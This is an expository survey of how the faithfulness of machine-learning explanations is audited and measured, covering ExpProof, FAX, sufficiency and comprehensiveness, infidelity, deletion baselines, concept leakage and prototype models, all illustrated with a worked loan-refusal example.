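Companies often refuse this kind of access because they want to keep their models secret. They may also have reasons to mislead. A bank would rather give a refused applicant a reason that she can't contest. Researchers have shown that providers can manipulate common explanation methods to give reassuring results. A regulator or a consumer group could collect the decisions and explanations that many people received and look for inconsistencies.

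*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take. It treats an explanation of a decision about x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f within R. In the lender's case, the explanation in a letter might be that the model refuses people with short employment. R is then everyone with short employment, and g predicts a refusal for all of them. An applicant whose only warning sign is short employment scores 0.2 and gets the loan, so she is a counterexample.

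The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom g and f disagree. If a third of the people with short employment have no other warning sign, the letter's local loss is one third. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

To do that, she needs to see several people from the same region. Let λ be the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, a sample of about

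1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people is enough, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the tolerance and ε₂ is the permitted error in the final estimate. They also prove a lower bound that grows almost as fast as 1/λ. With less data than that, every auditing method has some model and some set of explanations on which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a sample of a million applicants will contain on average one person from it.

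Regions can easily be that small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. Suppose an explanation approximates the model by a straight boundary within a ball around a point on the outer sphere. Either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one point in a billion. Real credit data don't lie on spheres, so this figure doesn't apply to them, but the example shows how a fairly simple model can make accurate explanations impossible to audit.

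Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to a model can never guarantee that the model is trustworthy. This seems right as a warning about high-dimensional models, but it is stronger than what they prove about auditing. Their lower bound concerns the worst case, and they accept that outsiders can audit some explanations of models with few inputs. Their auditor also receives a random sample of cases. An auditor who could choose which applications to submit might test many cases in a small region, although she would need to know which applications are realistic there. The results don't cover SHAP, because it isn't clear what region or simple rule a SHAP explanation corresponds to.

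Explanations can make it easier to audit the model itself. *XAudit* (2022) reports experiments in which they substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. However, it leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future work, and an auditor who distrusts the provider must allow for both.

### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptography offers a way to check the source of an explanation while the model stays secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that she carried out a computation correctly on secret data without revealing the data. If the lender adopted their system, it would work like this:

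1. **Commitment.** Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the lender can't later find other weights that match it. The lender also publishes the settings of the explanation method or commits to them in the same way. The model's architecture is public.
2. **Prediction.** The applicant submits her data and the model produces a decision.
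3. **Explanation.** The system runs a variant of LIME and reports the features with the largest coefficients in the fitted linear model. Random values from both the lender and the applicant determine which points near the application LIME tries, so the lender can't pick convenient ones.
4. **Proof.** The lender generates a proof that it drew the points properly, ran the committed model on them, and fitted the linear model correctly. To save computation, the proof doesn't repeat the fitting but only checks that the result is close enough to the best possible fit.
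5. **Verification.** The applicant's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

This prevents the lender from using one model for decisions and a nicer one for explanations, or from replacing the model after an audit. An applicant can check her own explanation without collecting anyone else's.

The costs depend on the variant of LIME. Ordinary LIME can give an empty explanation if the application is far from the decision boundary, because the model treats all the nearby points alike. BorderLIME first searches for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model around that point. Yadav and colleagues measured these averages on small neural networks:

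| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to verify it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

For every variant of ordinary LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, which is acceptable for a loan decision. But the experiments ran on a server with 64 processors, and the models were small. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the other models were forests of five or six decision trees. The experiments are not evidence that the method would be practical for a language model with billions of weights.

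A valid proof also leaves open whether the explanation is faithful. The lender's table is small enough to show this. Take a simplified version of LIME that weights all eight rows equally and keeps every feature. The best linear fit to the scores is

score ≈ 0.175 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.25C

where each letter is 1 if the warning sign is present and 0 if it is not. According to this formula, an applicant whose only warning sign is high debt scores 0.475 and gets the loan. The real model gives her 0.6 and refuses her. The formula also makes short employment look almost as important as high debt, although short employment never changes a decision. Nobody has cheated or miscalculated here, so the lender could attach a perfectly valid proof to this misleading explanation.

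Yadav and colleagues measure fidelity separately, as the share of nearby points on which the linear model and the original model agree. Over the eight rows, it would be six out of eight. They also point out that their system cannot detect a model trained to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a proof of how the lender trained the model.

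ExpProof can establish that a LIME explanation was computed from the model that made the decision. Whether LIME is a good method of explanation is a separate question, and Beyer and colleagues don't accept it as an explanation at all.

### Claims that the model can settle

The source of a sentence matters less if anyone can check the sentence by running the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with FAX, a system in which a language model explains another model's decisions. This isn't self-explanation, but a self-explaining system could also filter its own statements by running the model to check them.

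FAX first drafts an explanation and splits it into separate claims. Kim and colleagues call a claim directly model-verifiable if running the model on some concrete input would show whether the claim is true. "With lower debt and no missed payment, the model would have granted the loan" is such a claim. FAX tests doubtful claims by editing the input and running the model again, with up to three tests per claim. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges those it can't settle.

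Kim and colleagues tested FAX on programs that play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. A draft explanation might be that a program made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX can remove everything related to iron from the situation and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe.

To score an explanation, a language model used it to make five predictions about what the program would do in altered situations, and the researchers ran the program to see which were correct. FAX scored 0.46, and the best alternative scored 0.20. A version that reflected on its draft without testing it scored 0.18, so the improvement seems to come from running the model. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per question, against 14,900 for the same system without testing. No people took part in the evaluation. The score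 of 0.46 is not the share of statements that were true, because each explanation was tested on different predictions.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why accurate predictions are weak evidence of where an explanation came from. On three well-known data sets, including one on credit, a language model with no access to the target model scored 0.74, slightly better than FAX's 0.70 (chance was 0.5). It could apparently guess what a typical model would do. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each data set and retrained the target models. The language model's score fell (to 0.60 in the paper's table and 0.68 in its text), while FAX scored 0.71. An assessor with full access could test the lender's letters in the same way.

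Testing claims by execution can reject a true explanation when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the letter tells the applicant with all three warning signs that the model refused her because of her high debt. If a tester removes the debt, the model still refuses her for the other reason, so the claim appears to be false. A tester who changes only one input at a time will reject both real reasons. Removing both at once reveals them, but a model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to test.

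## Choosing a measure of faithfulness when measures disagree

A letter says that a model refused an applicant because of her high debt. One tester removes the debt from her application, and the letter fails because the model still refuses her. Another tester removes everything except the debt, and the letter passes because the model still refuses her. Neither tester made a mistake. Researchers have turned such tests into numerical measures of faithfulness, which can conflict in the same way, so an assessor has to choose between them.

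### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output that needs explaining, which for the lender is the refusal score. Let R be the set of features that the explanation cites. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures in 2020 for models that process text:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency is the drop in the score when a tester keeps only the cited features. A small drop favours the explanation, because it means those features can support the output by themselves. (The name is confusing, since a high number means the features are insufficient.) Comprehensiveness is the drop when the tester removes only the cited features. A large drop favours the explanation, because it means the output depended on them.

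The applicant scores 0.9. With high debt alone she would score 0.6, so a letter that cites only her debt has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Without the debt she would still score 0.9, so the letter's comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The table includes some other letters.

| Letter cites | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| High debt (A) | 0.3 | 0 |
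| Short employment (C) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A and a missed payment (B) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.8 |

The letter about debt scores better than the letter about short employment on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Among the letters that cite two signs, the one citing A and C scores best on sufficiency. The one citing A and B scores best on comprehensiveness, and those are the two things the applicant would have to fix to get the loan.

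As the last row shows, a letter that lists every feature always has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so a fair comparison needs explanations of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words in a text to the top 50%. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a subtler version of this problem in language models. Attribution methods spread their scores over the words differently, so the same test can destroy more information under one method than under another. The paper adjusts both measures for the expected loss of information.

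### Infidelity and Shapley values

Many explanations give each feature a number instead of picking out a few. For these, Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity in 2019. A tester changes the input by some amount I, works out what change in the score the attribution φ predicts, and compares the prediction with what happens:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

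φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by how much that feature changed. If the tester removes warning signs, φ·I is the sum of the attributions for the removed signs. Lower infidelity means the explanation is more faithful by this measure.

For the applicant, a natural attribution to test is the set of Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A sign's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the three warning signs are added one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, to an applicant who has none. High debt adds 0.5 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.7 in the one where only short employment is already there, and nothing in the three where the missed payment is already there. Its Shapley value is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 6, or about 0.283. The missed payment has the same value. Short employment adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 otherwise, so its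 value is about 0.233. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between her score and the 0.1 of someone with no signs.

High debt shares the top rank, yet removing it leaves her score at 0.9 because the missed payment on her record still keeps the score up. Debt gets its Shapley value from the orders in which it is added before the missed payment. Short employment ranks last, although it is the only sign whose removal alone would lower her score.

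An odd alternative to the Shapley values assigns 0 to high debt, 0 to the missed payment and 0.3 to short employment.

| Attribution for A, B and C | Infidelity, removing one sign at a time | Infidelity, removing every combination of signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.283, 0.283, 0.233 (Shapley) | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0, 0, 0.3 | 0 | 0.106 |

When the tester removes one sign at a time, the rival explanation scores perfectly, even though it gives no weight to either of the signs that can cause a refusal. When the tester also removes two or three signs together, the Shapley values score better. So a complete description of an infidelity measure has to include which changes the tester makes.

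### The choices inside a measure

These conflicts can also arise with models other than the lender's. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The paper proves that every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent. The proof uses a model that gives a score of 20 when all four of its on-off features are on, and three attributions that each put a different pair of features at the top.

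| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. Switching a feature on never lowers this model's score, so the measures can conflict even when a model doesn't behave erratically. But the proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show how often the measures conflict in practice.

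Shanklin and colleagues then write the measures in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which comparisons (ω) the tester makes between the original input and altered ones. The rule ℓ determines how much the model's response to each comparison counts in the explanation's favour. The rule 𝒜 combines the results into one number. The paper rewrites eight measures in this form without changing how each one ranks explanations. Six of them are below.

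| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | The attribution predicts the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with larger attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Cited features removed | The score drops | One comparison |
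| Area over the perturbation curve | Top feature removed, then the top two, and so on | The score drops early | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only cited features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored one after another to a blurred image | The score rises early | Average |

The two infidelity results in the lending example differ because they use different comparisons. The rule for combining results also matters. Multiplying every attribution by ten would not affect a correlation, but it would ruin the infidelity score. Faithfulness correlation can only show whether larger attributions go with larger effects, so an assessor who wants to know whether the numbers themselves are right should not rely on it.

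*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) illustrates how a judgment of faithfulness depends on what counts as success. It tests attributions for 116 internal features of a language model by changing the features and observing the effect. In one set of tests, SHAP's values correlated significantly with the size of the effects (0.256) but not with their direction (−0.054). A simpler method, which used the weights of a linear probe, reached 0.410 for direction. Anyone claiming on this evidence that SHAP is faithful would need to specify whether they meant the size or the direction of the effects. SHAP also looked less faithful when the intervention covered every word position instead of only the last one, which was the position that the attributions described.

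### One requirement or several?

The measures may disagree because researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness. One concept might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another requires only that the model's score drop when a tester removes the cited features. Or the measures may be imperfect instruments for a single quantity, like inaccurate thermometers that give different readings in the same room.

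Shanklin and colleagues take a position between these. They think faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. But they consider this requirement incomplete because it doesn't specify which claim the explanation makes. "The model refused you because of your high debt" can mean that the refusal depended on the debt, which is false, or that the debt was enough for a refusal, which is true. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second.

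The lending example supports them against the thermometer view. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree even though all eight rows of the table are known and every calculation is exact. Better measurement would not resolve the disagreement, because there is nothing left to discover about how this model behaves.

Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker. They argue that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, since each judges an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their framework includes only measures that work this way. It leaves out measures that alter the model itself, and it would leave out Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, which requires an explanation to match the network's values at every layer. Someone who accepts that standard has a different concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit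 their conclusion to measures for attributions and lists of cited features, and within those limits it seems right.

If the measures test different claims, an assessor should decide which claim matters to the recipient rather than average the scores. Averaging would make sense if the measures were noisy estimates of the same thing, but here an average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness would hide that the letter about debt is right in one sense and wrong in another. To choose between claims, Shanklin and colleagues suggest looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose (their own case is the notice that US lenders must send after a refusal). The applicant wants to know what to change, so the assessor should use comprehensiveness, which tests what the refusal depended on.

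The functional takes s as given, so we must first choose which output s represents. For example, s could be the decision itself, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan.

| Letter cites | Sufficiency of the decision | Comprehensiveness of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness no longer conflict. The letter about debt now does better than the letter about short employment on sufficiency and ties with it on comprehensiveness, and the letter that cites A and B has perfect results on both. The measures conflicted earlier because short employment changes the score but never the decision. An applicant cares about the decision, so the decision is the better output to use for her. The engineer considering raising the threshold still needs the scores. Decisions are also a coarse output, so many explanations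 would tie with a larger model.

### Testing the measures themselves

With a neural network there is no table of eight rows to consult, so noise can also add to the disagreement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used methods from psychological testing to measure how much. Psychologists distinguish a test's validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to, from its reliability, whether it gives consistent results. Checking the validity of a faithfulness measure would require knowing the true explanation. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create images for which they knew it, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. Reliability is easier to check, and although it doesn't guarantee validity, a measure can't be valid without it.

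They trained a small network to sort images into ten classes, and explained its outputs with four saliency methods. They added an edge detector, which draws outlines that look like a saliency map but ignores the network completely. Then they asked three questions about the measures:

- Does a measure rank the methods in the same order from one image to the next? The statistic for this is Krippendorff's α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones.
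- Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together across the images?
- Do different measures give similar scores to the same maps?

The measures' scores varied widely between images and depended on details such as whether a deleted pixel was replaced with the average colour or a random one. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that rankings of saliency methods can be untrustworthy and that the measures were not capturing the same notion of fidelity. They tested only one network so that they could examine the measures closely, and the problem may be larger or smaller in other networks.

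*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of these tests to other measures for images. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) begin *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* with a network that recognises digits pasted onto photographs. For this network, one measure of faithfulness ranked a simple attribution method first among three, and another ranked it last. They point out that if nobody can verify an opaque model's explanation, nobody can verify a score computed from it either.

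Their framework, MetaQuantus, therefore tests for signs that a measure has failed. A tester first makes small changes to the input or the model that leave the predicted class the same, and the measure's results should barely change. She then makes disruptive changes, and the results should change a lot. A measure that fails either test is a poor choice, and the tests can also help to choose a measure's settings. They can't settle a conflict like the lender's, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, even though each gives the same result for the applicant every time and would change if someone scrambled the model.

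*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines whether training a language model to do better on one measure of the faithfulness of its written reasoning improves its results on others. It treats all the measures as proxies and doesn't claim that any is valid. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from the work of Tomsett and colleagues that no single measure is authoritative, and that researchers should use several and report where they disagree. This is good advice as long as they also say what each measure tests, because measures that all delete features in the same way may agree because they share a flaw.

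### What happens when a tester deletes a feature

Removing a warning sign from the lender's table is harmless, because all eight combinations describe possible applicants. With other data, it is less clear what "removing" a feature means. To remove part of a digital photograph, a tester has to replace it with something else, such as black, the average colour, noise or a blurred copy. This replacement is called the baseline.

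The edited input may then be unlike anything in the model's training data, or *out-of-distribution*. Suppose a larger credit model uses income and mortgage payments, and a tester "removes" the income by setting it to zero. The edited application describes a person with no income who pays a large mortgage every month. The training data probably included no one like this, so the model's score for her is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. If the score changes a lot, the tester can't tell whether that is because the model relies on income or because the application is so unusual.

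*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examines two popular measures for images. Deletion replaces pixels with the baseline, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how fast the score falls. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the baseline and restores the original pixels in the same order. The paper compares more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. Their ranking under Deletion depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favors her own method.

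This can happen even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 10 units with a weight of 1, and 2 missed payments with a weight of 3. Setting the debt to zero moves her score by 10, and setting the missed payments to zero moves it by 6, so debt seems more important. If the tester instead adds the same small amount of noise, say 0.5, to each feature, the score moves by 0.5 for the debt and 1.5 for the missed payments, so missed payments seem more important. Picard and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. With zero as the baseline, the best methods under Deletion include those that multiply a feature's weight by its value. With uniform noise added, the best methods use only the model's sensitivity to each feature, though both groups of methods calculate correctly.

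Insertion gave much more stable rankings, but on average about 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution images, because it starts from an image that contains nothing real. It therefore mostly measures how the network handles such images, which makes it reliable but not valid as a measure of faithfulness.

Picard and colleagues found that the usual baselines involve a trade-off, because the more information they remove, the stranger the image becomes. Filling the gap with a realistic picture from a generative model doesn't solve this. For example, one classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a tester deletes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the feature the classifier relies on stays in the image. Picard and colleagues instead propose computing, for each network, an image that produces zero activity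 just before the last layer. This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the others, although the method for computing it isn't guaranteed to find the best such image.

Another remedy, called ROAR, is to delete the features from the training data and train a new network, so that edited images are no longer unfamiliar. However, the new network may learn to rely on other features, and a rejected applicant wants an explanation of the original model. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments because it can only evaluate an attribution method as a whole, not a single explanation.

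### What must come with a score

There is no standard measure of faithfulness with a standard pass mark. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly concern faithfulness, and another three do so in part. Few of the measures have clear thresholds for a good explanation. Some studies combine several measures into one score, but researchers have not agreed on how to do this. Researchers had applied only two of the 41 groups to explanations in natural language, the kind that many self-explaining systems give. The review did not run the measures, so it does not show how often they conflict.

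Dembinsky and colleagues also warn about metrics that developers build into the explanation method. If a system searches for the explanation with the best comprehensiveness, a high comprehensiveness score is not an independent check. A widely used alternative is to compare explanations with the features that human annotators marked as important, but this tends to measure plausibility. If a model relies on the snow, a truthful explanation will score low because people mark the animal.

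Without thresholds, they suggest comparing an explanation with a random one. Three possible letters to the lender's applicant cite two signs. Their comprehensiveness on the raw score averages about 0.43, and the letter that cites high debt and the missed payment gets 0.7, which is clearly better. Their sufficiency, where lower is better, averages 0.1, and the same letter gets 0.3, which is worse than picking two signs at random. Reporting only sufficiency would make a useful letter look like a failure.

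*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form to prevent such omissions. The paper lists five recurring problems collected from eleven earlier surveys. Researchers introduce metrics without saying which property the metrics measure, report results without the context in which they are valid, rarely test how sensitive a metric is, seldom discuss disagreements with other metrics, and often provide no working code. On the form, researchers supply this information, along with the metric's assumptions, known failures, limitations, and "gaming risk", meaning how a method could score well without being better. If metrics conflict, researchers must also say which property takes priority for the intended use and why.

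Their example, a card for Deletion, warns of two problems. An explanation could score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. Correlated features can also make a good explanation score badly, because the model then relies on a feature that the tester left in place. The lender's letter about debt has the second problem. The card also shows how easily such reports go wrong, because it treats a high Deletion score as good. In the original version, a smaller area under the curve is better, and the form has no field for the direction of the score.

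The card describes a metric in general, so a report on a particular system needs further entries. The lender might state the following about a letter that cites the applicant's high debt and missed payment.

| Entry | For this letter |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The refusal depended on the two cited signs together |
| Recipient and task | The applicant, who wants to know what to change |
| Model and output | The version that refused her; refusal counts as 1 and a loan as 0 |
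| Measure and direction | Comprehensiveness, where 1 is the best result |
| How the tester removes a sign | Changes it to "absent", which leaves a realistic application |
| Combining results | None, since there is only one letter; a claim about all letters must say whether it gives the average or the worst case |
| Result | 1 |
| Result for a random letter of the same length | 1/3 on average |
| Disagreement | Sufficiency on the raw score is 0.3, worse than random, because short employment raises the score; the decision takes priority for this recipient |
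| Gaming risk | A letter that cites all three signs also gets 1, so length must be fixed |

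## Testing models that are meant to be interpretable by design

The lender's eight-row table needs no measure of faithfulness, because anyone can read the model itself. Some researchers design larger models to keep as much of this advantage as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts these networks into five families by the form of their explanations: attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. In the designs below, the explanation is a step in computing the output, so an engineer can confirm that it plays some part in the decision, but it may still be a poor guide to what the decision depends on.

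### The case for building the explanation in

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes the best-known argument for models that are interpretable by design. If a post-hoc explanation matched the original model on every input, nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right about only 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants usually can't tell which group they are in.

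Rudin also doubts that opaque models are worth this risk. When the features are meaningful, as in credit files and criminal records, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. In one of her examples, a list of three rules based only on age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

Rudin's argument is strong for the lender, whose refusals follow from one sentence about debt and missed payments. It is weaker for photographs, because nobody can write useful rules about individual pixels. The argument applies fully only to models that a person can read from end to end, and the networks in the rest of this section are compromises that combine a readable stage with an ordinary neural network.

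### Self-explaining neural networks

Linear regression is easy to read because each feature has a fixed weight and the contributions add up. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the addition but let the weights depend on the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each h is a concept, a number that measures how strongly some readable feature is present in the input x. A neural network computes each θ, the relevance of the corresponding concept for that input. The explanation is the list of concepts with their relevances, so the list should be short. If no expert has named the concepts, the network learns its own, and a person interprets each one from the training examples that activate it most. In a network for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes.

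The formula alone guarantees very little. The lender's applicant scores 0.8 more than someone with no warning signs. Relevances of 0.4 for high debt, 0.4 for the missed payment and 0 for short employment add up to 0.8, but so do 0, 0 and 0.8. A network could produce either set, or give one to her and the other to a nearly identical applicant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability condition:

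‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for every x close to x₀

Two neighbouring inputs with similar concepts must therefore get similar relevances. The constant L can differ from one x₀ to another. In training, a penalty pushes each concept's relevance towards the rate at which the output changes with that concept. To measure stability afterwards, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search near an input for the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the concepts. Their networks' explanations were much more stable than those from LIME, SHAP and several other post-hoc methods. On the handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one.

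A stable explanation isn't always faithful. A model with a sharp threshold gives some similar inputs very different outputs, and a faithful explanation has to change at the threshold too. The penalty also favours relevances that describe small changes to the input. For the lender's applicant, removing one sign at a time gives relevances of 0, 0 and 0.3, which put all the weight on the one sign that never changes a decision.

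"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" tests faithfulness partly by setting a concept's relevance to zero and checking whether the prediction falls as much as the relevance suggests. When the model's score is a sum of concept values h(x), each multiplied by its relevance θ(x), removing the first concept lowers the score by exactly θ₁(x)h₁(x), whatever the network computed θ₁ from. The model's design guarantees this result, so the test is not an independent check of faithfulness. An assessor would learn more by changing the input itself.

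### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model, like the X-ray model of Koh and colleagues, is stricter because only the concept ratings reach the last step. Koh and colleagues trained the part that rates the concepts (g) and the part that predicts the grade from the ratings (f) in three ways. They trained the two separately, with f learning from human ratings; they trained g first and then trained f on g's ratings; and they trained both together, so that training adjusted g's ratings to improve f's predictions.

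In the last two cases, f can learn to use information in the ratings that is unrelated to their names. Researchers call this concept leakage. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as hidden information about the final label in the concept layer, and concludes that readable concepts need independent auditing.

An invented example shows how leakage can happen. A lender's network reads an applicant's bank statements, scores one concept, "high debt", from 0 to 1, and uses only that score to predict whether the applicant will default. Applicants fall into four equally common types.

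| High debt? | Gambling payments? | Rating for "high debt" | Defaults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.8 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 | No |

If a tester rounds the ratings to 0 or 1, all of them are correct, so the concept looks perfect. Debt is useless for predicting default here, because half of the people with high debt default and so do half of the others. Yet f can predict every default by learning to refuse anyone rated 0.9 or 0.2, because the small differences between ratings depend on who gambles. An applicant with high debt who gambles would hear that her debt was the problem. If she paid it off, her rating would drop to 0.2 and the model would refuse her again.

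Several tests would reveal this.

- The tester can round the ratings before f receives them and retrain f. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Some loss would be innocent, since a rating of 0.6 may express real doubt about a concept.
- She can compare people who have the same true label. Among applicants with high debt, the rating still separates those who default from those who don't. This would be legitimate if the higher ratings went to people with larger debts, so she also has to check the amounts.
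- She can edit something outside the concept. Deleting the gambling payments from a statement moves the debt rating from 0.9 to 0.8, although the debt is the same.
- She can replace the ratings with correct human labels. If the predictions get worse, f was relying on something that the labels don't contain.

ConceptSMILE automates a version of the third test. It alters regions of an image, records how the rating for each concept shifts, and fits a second model to those shifts. On photographs of the retina, the second model accounted for about 85% of the variation for one of the two systems that supplied the concepts, so that system's ratings respond predictably to changes in the image. Predictable ratings could still contain information about the diagnosis, so an assessor must also check which regions affect each rating.

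Asking the developer how f was trained also helps. If f learned only from human yes-or-no labels, it could not have learned a code hidden in the decimals.

### Prototypes

Prototype models explain their decisions with examples. In *This Looks Like That*, Chaofan Chen and colleagues (2019) built a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing patches of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches it has learned from training images. Each comparison gives a similarity score. The network multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a total for each species. For example, a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype with a weight of 2 adds 1.8 to the species' total.

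The sum is easy to check, but the network measures similarity between lists of numbers computed from the patches, so it may count two patches as similar for a reason nobody would guess by looking at them. A birdwatcher who sees two beaks side by side will assume that beak shape matters, when the network may have matched the background colour. The tester can recolour the background and see whether the similarity score changes.

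A prototype may also matter less than the explanation suggests. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025), Liu, Ma and colleagues tested two prototype models by masking the prototypes that supposedly characterised each class. They report that neither model explained its classes faithfully by this test. They were also proposing a rival design, so someone without a stake in the result should repeat the test.

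### When the highlighted part does not drive the prediction

Researchers have tested built-in explanations especially thoroughly in graph neural networks. These take a set of nodes and the links between them as input, for example the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a common self-explainable design, an extractor e selects a small part of the graph G, and a classifier g sees only that part:

f(G) = g(e(G))

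The selected subgraph is the explanation. As with the concept bottleneck, the design guarantees that the last step uses only this subgraph, but the extractor that selects it takes the whole graph as input.

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compares the explanations of four self-explainable graph neural networks, some of them based on prototypes, with random subgraphs of the same size. The tests used two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. The first measure, which corresponds to sufficiency, is the share of cases in which the prediction switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the network sees only the explanation. The second, which corresponds to comprehensiveness, is the same share when the network sees everything except the explanation. Some of the results, averaged over five training runs, are below.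 BBBP is a set of molecules, and Ba2Motif is a set of artificial graphs that each contain one of two shapes.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Only the explanation (low is good) | Only a random part | Without the explanation (high is good) | Without a random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, BBBP | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, BBBP | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| PIGNN+T, Ba2Motif | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
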